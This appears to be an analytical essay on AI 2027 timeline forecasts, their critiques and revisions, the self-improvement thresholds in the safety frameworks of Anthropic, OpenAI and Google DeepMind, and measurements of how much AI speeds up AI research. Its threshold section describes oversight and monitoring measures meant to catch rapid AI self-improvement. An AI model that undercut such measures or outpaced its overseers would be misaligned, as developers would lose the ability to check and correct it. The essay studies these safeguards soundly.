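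Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote this ending by asking what would most likely leave people in control, starting from the same crisis. They did not estimate that five years would be enough, and they warn that the ending is not a recommendation. They also describe alignment as a young field whose experts disagree about what is safe. Safety planners can learn from the order of events, in particular that OpenBrain gives up most of its speed to get AI it can check, but it would be a mistake to treat the three months as a forecast.

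### Newman's critique

Steve Newman's *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* calls the forecast thorough and unusually candid, but doesn't accept it as strong evidence for any particular date. Newman objects that the forecast consists of many guesses, each depending on the one before, so nobody should be as confident in the conclusion as in any single step. For the step to superintelligence, for example, Kokotajlo and Lifland first guess that the gap has two parts and then guess the size of each. Newman is right, and the range that ends after 2100 suggests that the forecasters would agree. His objection applies more strongly to readers who remember only the year in the forecast's title.

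Newman's other main objection is based on Amdahl's law. Besides experiments, research at an AI company involves collecting and cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking models for safety, and a 2,000x speed-up is hardly possible if any of these stays slow. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that choosing better experiments can make up for slow ones, but Newman was unconvinced. He argued that progress is not simply the product of two skills, and that AI will probably learn to choose experiments late, after it has learned to carry them out.

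Kokotajlo replied in the comments that the forecast already takes these bottlenecks into account, though he stressed how uncertain it is. He referred Newman to arguments by Ryan Greenblatt, who did not co-write the scenario. Greenblatt pointed out that the milestones refer to the AI's weakest relevant skill, so a superhuman AI researcher by definition leaves no task that only people can do, and that such an AI also works 30 times as fast as a person. If it were no better than a person at 1% of the work, that 1% would still go 30 times faster, and the limit on the overall speedup would be 3,000x instead of 100x.

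In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman accepted the definition and withdrew his claim that slow tasks would limit progress after each milestone. But he added that AI which meets such a demanding definition might take longer to build. He is right, because the definition makes the multiplier easier to defend only by making the milestone harder to reach on time. Someone who doubts that AI will soon be good at every part of the research can accept the 25x multiplier and still reject the August 2027 date.

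The same problem affects the superhuman coder. Lifland argued that months-long coding projects are vague and hard to grade, much like other kinds of work, so AI that can do them should soon be able to do those other kinds too. Newman took this to mean that the superhuman coder would be close to general human-level AI. If so, the company would have to build AI that capable without a superhuman coder's help.

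Compute could still be a bottleneck under any definition. Greenblatt thought that much better taste and flawless execution could make each experiment more than 100 times as useful. In a later essay, *When Decades Become Days*, Newman tried to work out what a 2,500x speed-up would take. In his example, AI chooses experiments that are 10 times better, learns 5 times as much from each, avoids the bugs that would have ruined half of them, and needs 25 times less compute per experiment. Those factors multiply to 2,500, but any one of them would be a remarkable achievement. Like the 417x figure, the example is also a product of guessed effects.

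Newman also expects surprises to cause delays, since complicated projects nearly always take longer than planned. Kokotajlo called this a reasonable criticism of the forecast's dates, because forecasting resembles planning and probably shares its bias. Greenblatt noted that the bias doesn't affect the multipliers in the same way. If research is harder than expected, it is harder both with AI and without it. The extra difficulty should be counted in the unaided times of 4, 19 and 95 years.

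The later essay also objects that OpenBrain's AI gets too little experience outside the laboratory. Waymo has spent many years improving its self-driving cars by watching them on real roads. When it rented a parking space next to apartment buildings in San Francisco, the cars gathered there at night and honked at each other, which its engineers had evidently not foreseen. OpenBrain has no time to discover problems this way. Its AI has to become superhuman at biology and business with little help from biologists and little practice at running a business.

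This matters less for the 5x and 25x multipliers, since an AI company can test AI research on its own computers. But it is a serious objection to the last milestone, which requires AI to be far better than people at everything. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that skill at AI research will mostly carry over to other fields, and one of the replies to Newman's original post concedes that they "didn't justify it thoroughly". The story allows one month for the step that depends on this assumption.

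## How the AI 2027 authors revised their numbers

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the research group behind AI 2027, have revised their forecasts four times since the scenario came out. They first moved their dates back by more than a year. In 2026 they moved them forward again, and the dates are now close to those in the original scenario.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
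|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Early 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

A company has an automated coder once it would rather lose all its human engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is somewhat easier to reach than the superhuman coder, which must also be 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

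### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaces the separate forecasts behind AI 2027 with a single simulation. It starts from METR's time horizon, which is the length of coding task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete with a given reliability. The forecasters guess the time horizon an automated coder needs, and the model estimates how much effective compute it takes to reach it. The model then simulates how fast effective compute grows as an AI company adds chips and staff and as AI helps with the research. After the automated coder arrives, the model simulates how AI's research taste improves to the level of the best human researcher and beyond.

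With Lifland's median inputs, the new model has a superhuman coder arriving in December 2031. The closest equivalent among the AI 2027 models gave January 2027, almost five years earlier. (A version of the old model with steady exponential growth in time horizons gave September 2028, which makes the gap a little over three years.) The five years break down roughly as follows:

| Change to the model | Delay |
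|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
| Software progress also depends on compute for experiments | 1 year |
| Compute and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Other inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

Part of the two-year item is a correction for diminishing returns. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, software progress would double in speed and stay twice as fast. But a company that makes two years of progress in one year faces problems that are two years harder, with only one year's growth in staff and compute to solve them. The forecasters hadn't realised that their model left this out. The error is small over a few months but grows if a speed-up lasts for years.

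The old model also overestimated the speed-up from AI that was only partway to a superhuman coder. It assumed that AI halfway to that level, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, would provide half the speed-up on a logarithmic scale. If AI gives no speed-up today and a superhuman coder gives 5x, the halfway point is $\sqrt{5}$, or 2.2x. The new model's intermediate values are much lower. About half of the difference comes from a bug in the old interpolation, and the other half comes from the forecasters choosing an optimistic method.

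Little of the five-year delay was a response to news. About 0.6 years came from AI's time horizons at 80% reliability growing more slowly than expected, and most of the rest came from changes to the modelling. Kokotajlo's intuition was still that roughly the events of AI 2027 would happen, a year or two late, but he trusted the model more and moved to later dates.

### Can better research taste feed on itself?

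AI 2027 goes from a superhuman coder to superintelligence within a year because each doubling of the research speed-up takes only about 0.7 times as long as the one before. The new model covers the case where only research taste improves, with no extra compute and no further help from coding. Whether each doubling would still take less time than the one before depends on how much more the best researchers get out of each experiment than typical ones, how fast AI's taste improves, and how fast ideas get harder to find.

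In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so taste alone does not make progress accelerate. Going from AI 2027's 25x to its 2,000x takes a little over six doublings. If the first doubling takes a month, six take about three months at AI 2027's ratio and ten months at the revised ratio. Most of the difference comes from a lower estimate of how fast AI's taste improves. The forecasters based that estimate on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other skills.

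Each doubling is faster than the last in 38% of simulations, and in 17% the doublings speed up at least as much as in AI 2027. Because the model includes growth in compute, progress can be fast even when research taste alone wouldn't make it accelerate. With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year. Simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives early also tend to have faster progress afterward, because some of the same inputs make AI more useful both before and after that point. Among simulations with a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have doublings that shrink faster than in AI 2027's median.

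### METR's eight-parameter alternative

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa published a model with eight, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Kwa mainly objected that the larger model was extremely sensitive to one parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. Changing that parameter could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo had also found the previous December that assuming steady exponential growth in time horizons delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034.

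Kwa leaves time horizons out. Software efficiency $S$ improves at the rate

$$\dot S = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}$$

where $L$ is human labour, $C$ is compute and $f$ is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so if AI can do half of them, the others get twice as much human labour. As software and compute improve, $f$ rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it.

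The exponent $\beta$ captures diminishing returns, which the old AI 2027 model ignored. Kwa assumes that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026 and puts $\beta$ between 0.3 and 1. If $\beta$ is in the middle of that range and growth stays at that rate, permanently doubling research output eventually makes software 2.9 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. The lead levels off at about eight months, whereas in the old model it would grow by a year every year.

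Kwa's median date for AI automating 99% of AI research is 2032. The remaining tasks would then get 100 times as much human labour, but compute limits how much that labour speeds up research. Kwa's range for $\alpha$ is roughly 0.1 to 0.35, so research would go only about 1.6 to 5 times as fast as it would with the same compute and no AI. Even 5x is well below the 25x that AI 2027 gives for a superhuman AI researcher. Research output in Kwa's model still rises 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035, in large part because compute keeps growing.

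Several of Kwa's assumptions are deliberately conservative. In the model, AI never takes over the last few tasks, and research taste isn't a separate ability that could become superhuman. After about 15 hours of work, Kwa concluded that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people choose to slow it down. This is some evidence that the larger model's forecasts don't depend on its complexity. But the agreement is not independent confirmation, because Kwa started from the AI Futures Model and took many inputs from other forecasts.

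### Earlier dates in April

The forecasters began to reverse the delay within months. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

This time the main reason was new evidence. METR had revised its time-horizon measurements, and newly tested models continued the fast growth that began in 2024. Kokotajlo shortened his assumed doubling time for the time horizon from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. They also noted how quickly coding agents were spreading. Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by February, nine months after its release.

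Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. So a good part of his shift came from a new guess about the required time horizon, which can't be settled with METR's data.

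### Extrapolating coding uplift

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now give the most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times as much work a company's software engineers can do with AI.

Their simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. They subtract one because an uplift of 1x means no help at all. If uplift is $U_0$ now, an automated coder needs $U_{AC}$, and uplift minus one doubles every $D$ months, the wait is

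$$D \times \log_2\frac{U_{AC}-1}{U_0-1}$$

Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2x now, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20x. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, the automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

The evidence on current uplift ranges from a METR study that found almost none to a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated 4x. Changing one of Kokotajlo's inputs at a time gives:

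| Input | Wait in months | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift now 1.7x | 24 | August 2028 |
| Uplift now 1.04x | 44 | April 2030 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling every 7 months | 30 | February 2029 |
| Automated coder needs 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound, and Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7x for research labour as a whole. The 3.5-month doubling time comes from Anthropic's surveys, corrected for a model that was ahead of the company's usual trend. Lifland thinks the true doubling time is longer, and each extra month delays the automated coder by a little over four months.

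The target uplift matters much less. Raising it from 20x to 32x, as the full model suggests, adds less than four months to the forecast. This is an improvement over using time horizons, where nobody knows whether the target should be a month of work or a century. The weakness is now the starting uplift, because uplift is hard to measure, and when it is close to 1x, a small error makes a large difference to uplift minus one.

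The full AI Futures Model uses the same inputs but lets growth speed up as AI gets close to doing all the coding. It also makes forecasts from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave almost the same date, and became somewhat more confident as a result. The agreement deserves less weight than Kokotajlo gives it, because the same person guessed the inputs to all three. Lifland and colleagues also disclose that Lifland saw the simple uplift model's predictions before choosing the uplift inputs.

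The AI 2027 authors clarified in August that their dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If a government or company slowed development, the resulting delay would therefore not prove them wrong.

### How fast is reality compared with AI 2027?

The forecasters also grade the scenario itself. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, the estimate rose to about 75% in July, and the August update gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures are counted and how they are averaged.

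At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. Superintelligence, which the scenario places 32 months after publication, would take about 43 months at 75%, arriving in late 2028. These dates assume that progress stays at the same fraction of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected compute and staff to grow more slowly in later years, which would lower that fraction unless AI made up the difference.

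The measures in the average varied widely. Benchmark scores, spending on data centres and company revenue were fairly close to the scenario, but in the February grading the research speed-up had advanced at only about 17% of the predicted pace. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalls that the scenario had AI speeding up software progress 1.5x by early 2026.

Part of the shortfall comes from a revised starting point, because the forecasters now think AI was helping less in early 2025 than they believed when they wrote the scenario. Suppose they had predicted a rise from 1.2x to 1.5x, and later decided that the real figures were 1.0x and 1.3x. AI's contribution would have grown as much as predicted, but 1.3x is only a third of the way from 1.2x to 1.5x.

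But better benchmark scores speed up research only if researchers can also rely on the AI's work. Halstead suggests that problems with AI's reasoning and alignment have already held uplift down and could become the bottleneck. The gap is even larger for task lengths inside companies. Naam finds that, at 80% success, the scenario's predicted tasks are 111 times longer than OpenAI's and 114 times longer than Google's, though part of this gap again comes from how messy real research tasks are.

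### The November reversal

METR's report on Anthropic changed the forecasts again within five days. The AI Futures Project took METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled, with about 80% of the acceleration due to AI, and concluded that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is $2^{0.8}$, or 1.74.) Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although this measure had previously lagged furthest behind it.

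Under Redwood Research's formula, if two thirds of progress comes from algorithms, an overall speed-up of 1.7x requires staff to get about 3.7 times as much done. In August, Kokotajlo had estimated an uplift of 2x for coding alone. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the group's, the chance of a 1.7x speed-up by November had been less than 4%.

All the forecasters who worked on the update now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, which the update urges them to do. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. The different methods point to these dates for the superhuman AI researcher:

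| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's research taste continues | July or September 2027 |
| Recent growth in speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index continues | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's data on how much of each research task AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Staff estimates of labour uplift keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

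The February date should carry the least weight. It comes from the few simulations that matched a result that was very unlikely under the model, and those simulations have the most extreme inputs. The forecasters get later dates when they also require the simulations to show a speed-up of only 1.2x in May 2026. They are still trying to work out why the model was wrong, and describe that analysis as highly preliminary.

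AI may be speeding up progress by less than 1.7x. If the total speedup is 1.3x, the bottom of METR's range, and AI's share is still 80%, AI's part would be about 1.2x. If AI caused less than half of a full doubling, as Tadepalli has argued, its part is below 1.4x. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

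Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, also objects to the assumption that a superhuman AI researcher would soon lead to AI that outperforms experts in every field. The report on Anthropic concerns the automation of AI research, so it cannot show that this would happen, and it doesn't answer Newman's objection that AI would lack experience outside the laboratory. Tadepalli's point doesn't affect the date for a superhuman AI researcher, but it is a good reason to treat the forecast for all white-collar work as much less certain.

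Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks forecasters should have done much of this updating months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast their own research was going.

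## Speed-up thresholds in company safety rules and the speed-ups measured so far

METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled affected more than forecasts, because a doubling is also the danger level in Anthropic's safety rules. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar rules, which call for stronger safeguards if AI research speeds up enough. OpenAI says it worries that new capabilities and their risks could start to appear faster than its oversight can handle.

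### Anthropic: two years of progress in one

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, gives two ways to reach the threshold for automated research. One is AI that could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

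1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as its baseline.
2. It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
3. Progress seems likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years at the baseline pace. This is a 2x multiplier for AI progress as a whole, including the part that comes from more compute. In Anthropic's example, a company's compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, so its effective compute grows ninefold. Two years of that growth in one year would be 81x. Growth of 18x, or twice nine, would be only about 1.3 years' worth of progress.

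The baseline has changed over time. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, or roughly 1,000-fold over two years. Against that baseline, 81-fold growth in a year would be a speed-up of only 1.24x. The wording in February 2026 was still "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could also mean doubling researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant the pace of progress itself.

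The current baseline is either the rate Anthropic would expect or the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI, whichever is faster. This makes the threshold harder to reach. Progress on Epoch AI's index became 90% faster in 2024, probably because of reasoning models. A company that matched this would have nearly doubled the pace of 2018 to 2024 without automating anything. If that faster pace is now the baseline, doubling it means progressing almost four times as fast as before 2024.

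Reaching the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans ambitious security projects, complete logs of its critical AI development work (with AI searching them for problems), regular alignment assessments, and risk reports that at least one outside party reviews. It recommends much more for the industry as a whole, such as a strong argument that even a top-tier state could not steal the model and that the model has no dangerous goals. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this standard alone, but it promises that if it has a clear lead over its competitors, it will delay development until it can make such an argument.

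### OpenAI: a model generation in a fifth of the time

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one, called High, when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI must then tighten security.

One assistant for each researcher multiplies labour by at most 2, and by about 1.3 under the harshest penalty for parallel work mentioned earlier. If two thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms, Redwood Research's formula gives overall progress 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast. OpenAI's researchers may already get as much help as one assistant each would provide. Their survey answers about what they would give up to keep their agents imply that each person gets about 1.67 times as much done. But they were comparing themselves with a team without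 today's best agents, while the baseline for OpenAI's threshold is 2024.

OpenAI classes a model as Critical if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it produces a new model generation "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" and sustains that pace for several months. The company must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet its Critical standard.

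Taking a fifth of the time means a 5x speed-up. On the same assumptions, and with compute growing as usual, algorithms would have to improve seven times as fast, which would take about 34 times as much research labour. Anthropic's 2x would take about five times as much. OpenAI's stopping point is therefore much further away than the point at which Anthropic adds safeguards.

OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, its first two reasoning models, sped up to four weeks. Since the threshold is a fivefold speed-up, this implies that the original step took 20 weeks. The actual step took about 14 weeks if measured from the preview of o1 to the announcement of o3, 19 weeks between their full releases, or 31 weeks from the preview of o1 to the release of o3. A fivefold speed-up would therefore shorten it to between just under three weeks and just over six, depending on the dates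 used. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on LessWrong, objects that OpenAI defines neither a "generational improvement" nor "several months", so nobody can measure whether a model has crossed the line.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because most of it dates from 2023 and no longer fits the systems the company is building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). At the end of September, the company was still working on a framework for the evidence it wants to require before training continues (OpenAI, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*).

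The old thresholds were still in use that month. OpenAI has already rated Astra Critical in another field, cybersecurity, where the framework has nearly the same instruction to halt development (*Path to Astra*). OpenAI restricted work on the model, added safeguards and then released it. A Critical rating for self-improvement might likewise cause a pause of weeks, since OpenAI decides when its safeguards are good enough.

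The safeguards can also slow research. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring, which is now mandatory for reinforcement learning on its more capable models, adds about 20% to the compute they need. If every experiment needed 20% more compute, algorithms would improve about 8% more slowly by Redwood Research's formula.

### Google DeepMind: a threshold without a number

Google DeepMind originally included a speed-up figure in its safety rules but later removed it. Under the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), a model reached the lower threshold for AI research if it could significantly accelerate work at a leading laboratory, for example by making algorithmic progress three times as fast. Under the September 2025 version, a model reaches it if its use has led to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". A separate threshold covers AI that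 can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. The company's response includes tighter protection of the model and a review of the safety argument before large-scale use, even inside Google.

The original 3x figure covered only algorithmic progress. If algorithms account for two thirds of all progress, it corresponds to about 2.3x for overall progress, which is close to Anthropic's threshold. The later wording can't be converted into an overall figure.

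| Threshold | Multiplier for overall AI progress | Baseline | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | 2x | Fastest sustained pace without much AI help, or the expected pace if faster | Security projects, full logging, external review |
| OpenAI, High | Roughly 1.1x to 1.3x | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | Tighter security |
| OpenAI, Critical | 5x for several months | Progress in 2024 | Halt until safeguards meet the Critical standard |
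| Google DeepMind, 2024 version | About 2.3x (3x for algorithms) | Not stated | Tighter security |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 version | No number | "Historical rates" | Tighter security, safety review before wide use |

### Trials with software developers

The best-designed measurements of AI's effect on productivity are randomised trials, but they cover ordinary software work, which is only part of AI research. In METR's first trial, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI for each one.

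Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed AI had cut it by 20%. That estimate implies they worked 1.25 times as fast with AI, but they actually worked 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

That result is out of date as a measure of coding speed, because the tools date from early 2025 and have improved greatly since. The gap between the speed-up people believed they got and the measured effect may have persisted, and it matters for every staff survey.

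In its 2026 follow-up, METR tested newer tools and measured speed-ups of about 1.2x for developers from the first trial and 1.04x for new recruits. METR thinks both figures are too low. Participants had to do about half of their tasks without AI, which discouraged the people who found it most useful from joining, and some participants left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. If half of all developers worked twice as fast with AI but refused to take part, and the rest worked 1.1 times as fast, even a well-run trial would measure only 1.1x.

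This problem gets worse as AI improves, since fewer developers will agree to work without it. A company could require its staff to take part, but it would lose some of their output during the trial, and the loss would be larger the more AI speeds up their work.

### Anthropic's staff surveys

Surveys avoid this cost by asking people to imagine working without AI. In late 2025, Anthropic asked some of its heaviest users of Claude how much more productive it made them. The median answer was about 2x and the mean was over 3x. In its broader survey in spring 2026, the geometric mean was 4x. (A geometric mean limits the influence of a few very high answers. For answers of 2x and 8x it is 4x, while the ordinary average is 5x.)

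Anthropic did not treat the 4x as a fourfold acceleration of AI progress. It notes in its policy that doubling research inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress. In August 2026, it said publicly that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Redwood Research's formula gives a similar result. If algorithms account for two thirds of progress, four times the labour makes overall progress about 1.8 times as fast. If the staff overestimated their productivity by the same factor as METR's developers, the 4x falls to 2.7x and overall progress is 1.5 times as fast. Nobody knows whether this correction applies to AI researchers, who use better tools and have more practice with them.

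METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on such a survey in its risk report of February 2026. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. It also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. In the full review, METR added that much of Anthropic's case rested on unpublished evidence, which readers couldn't check.

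By November the reported uplift was higher still. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, mentions informal reports from Anthropic staff of about 12x with internal models. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its Anthropic assessment, then asks how much uplift a doubling of progress would take, and works backwards in three steps:

- Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast.
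- If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, the labour speed-up must be the square of that, or 4x to 9x.
- Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, so after several months the required uplift rises to perhaps 10x.

Cotra finds that this matches the 12x surprisingly well. This is a useful but loose consistency check. Without the third step, 12 times the labour would make overall progress nearly three times as fast by Redwood Research's formula, so the match depends on how fast ideas get harder to find, which Cotra doesn't measure. Staff who get a 6x uplift but overestimate it by a factor of two would also report 12x, and 6x is within the range from the second step.

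Cotra's 10x means that researchers work ten times as fast, which is worth much more than having ten times as many of them.

### More code than software

Even when researchers count output instead of asking people how productive they feel, the measured speed-up can depend on what they count. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match either increase.

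Amdahl's law explains how this can happen. A release takes design, testing, review and decisions about what to build, as well as coding. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and the rest stays the same, releases go up by 30% when coding was originally about 36% of the work. On those figures, even instantaneous coding would raise them by only 56%. (This assumes that both of the study's figures describe the same programmers, and that a release is as much work as before.)

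When code takes less work to produce, people also build tools they would previously have done without, try several versions of an idea, or let an agent write 500 lines where a person would have found a way to do it in 50. These things can be worth doing, but most are less valuable than the code people wrote when it took more work. Downloads are a rough measure of value, and they haven't kept up with releases, which suggests that some of the extra releases were of little use to anyone.

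This also applies to the eightfold increase in code per engineer at Anthropic. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time on coding and half on other work, and that finished projects need the two in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, engineers could then only double the number of projects they finish and the amount of code they write for them. For code to increase eightfold, much of it would have to contribute less to each project.

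Most experiments don't lead to an improvement, so research output doesn't directly measure progress. A team that tests three times as many ideas makes three times as much progress only if the additional ideas are as good as the ones it would have tested anyway. Researchers usually start with their best ideas, so the additional ones are probably worse.

### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure tracks what AI can do and gives little information about how much time it saves. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that time horizons on mostly software-related tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

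Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the original version's doubling time as four months. Going from four months to 3.6 would make progress on this measure about 11% faster, far short of doubling its pace. But METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in the new version, so the two doubling times aren't strictly comparable.

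An AI with a time horizon of 27 hours fails half of the tasks of that length, and somebody has to find out which half, so the horizon doesn't measure how many hours a researcher saves. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and answers that METR can check. Researchers at OpenAI give agents messier work, and in October the agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. Time horizons also leave out the time researchers spend waiting for compute, which no improvement in coding can remove.

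METR tested judgement separately, and the results were much weaker. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, the main open question is how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to work whose success is hard to define or slow to confirm, such as choosing a research direction. Research taste falls into this category, and the largest multipliers in AI 2027 depend on it.

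Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. Models' current weakness in judgement is therefore a reason to doubt that AI is already close to speeding up research tenfold, but it could still do so later.

### Google DeepMind: no speed-up, or a major factor

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more compute and investment in the organisation.

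The next month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, appeared to say something different. In an interview covered by The News International (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains.

The two statements could both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress might have slowed down without AI, and AI might be what kept it steady. If unaided progress would have fallen to 70% of its earlier pace, for example, the progress multiplier would be about 1.4x even though the index rose no faster than before. Kavukcuoglu gave no figure, and "major factor" is vague enough to cover a multiplier of that size.

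Whether a company has reached the threshold therefore depends on the baseline. Google DeepMind uses historical rates of progress, so a company that relied heavily on AI for its research would remain below the threshold as long as its progress continued at the historical rate.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure a speed-up inside an AI company is METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

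The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers | 1.4x |
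| METR's overall judgement | About 2x, with 1.3x and 3x both unsurprising |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when other developers are included. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, in which case part of the acceleration is measurement error. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. This does not address Tadepalli's objection, which is about compute for experiments. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Lorica adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not apply to more complex work.

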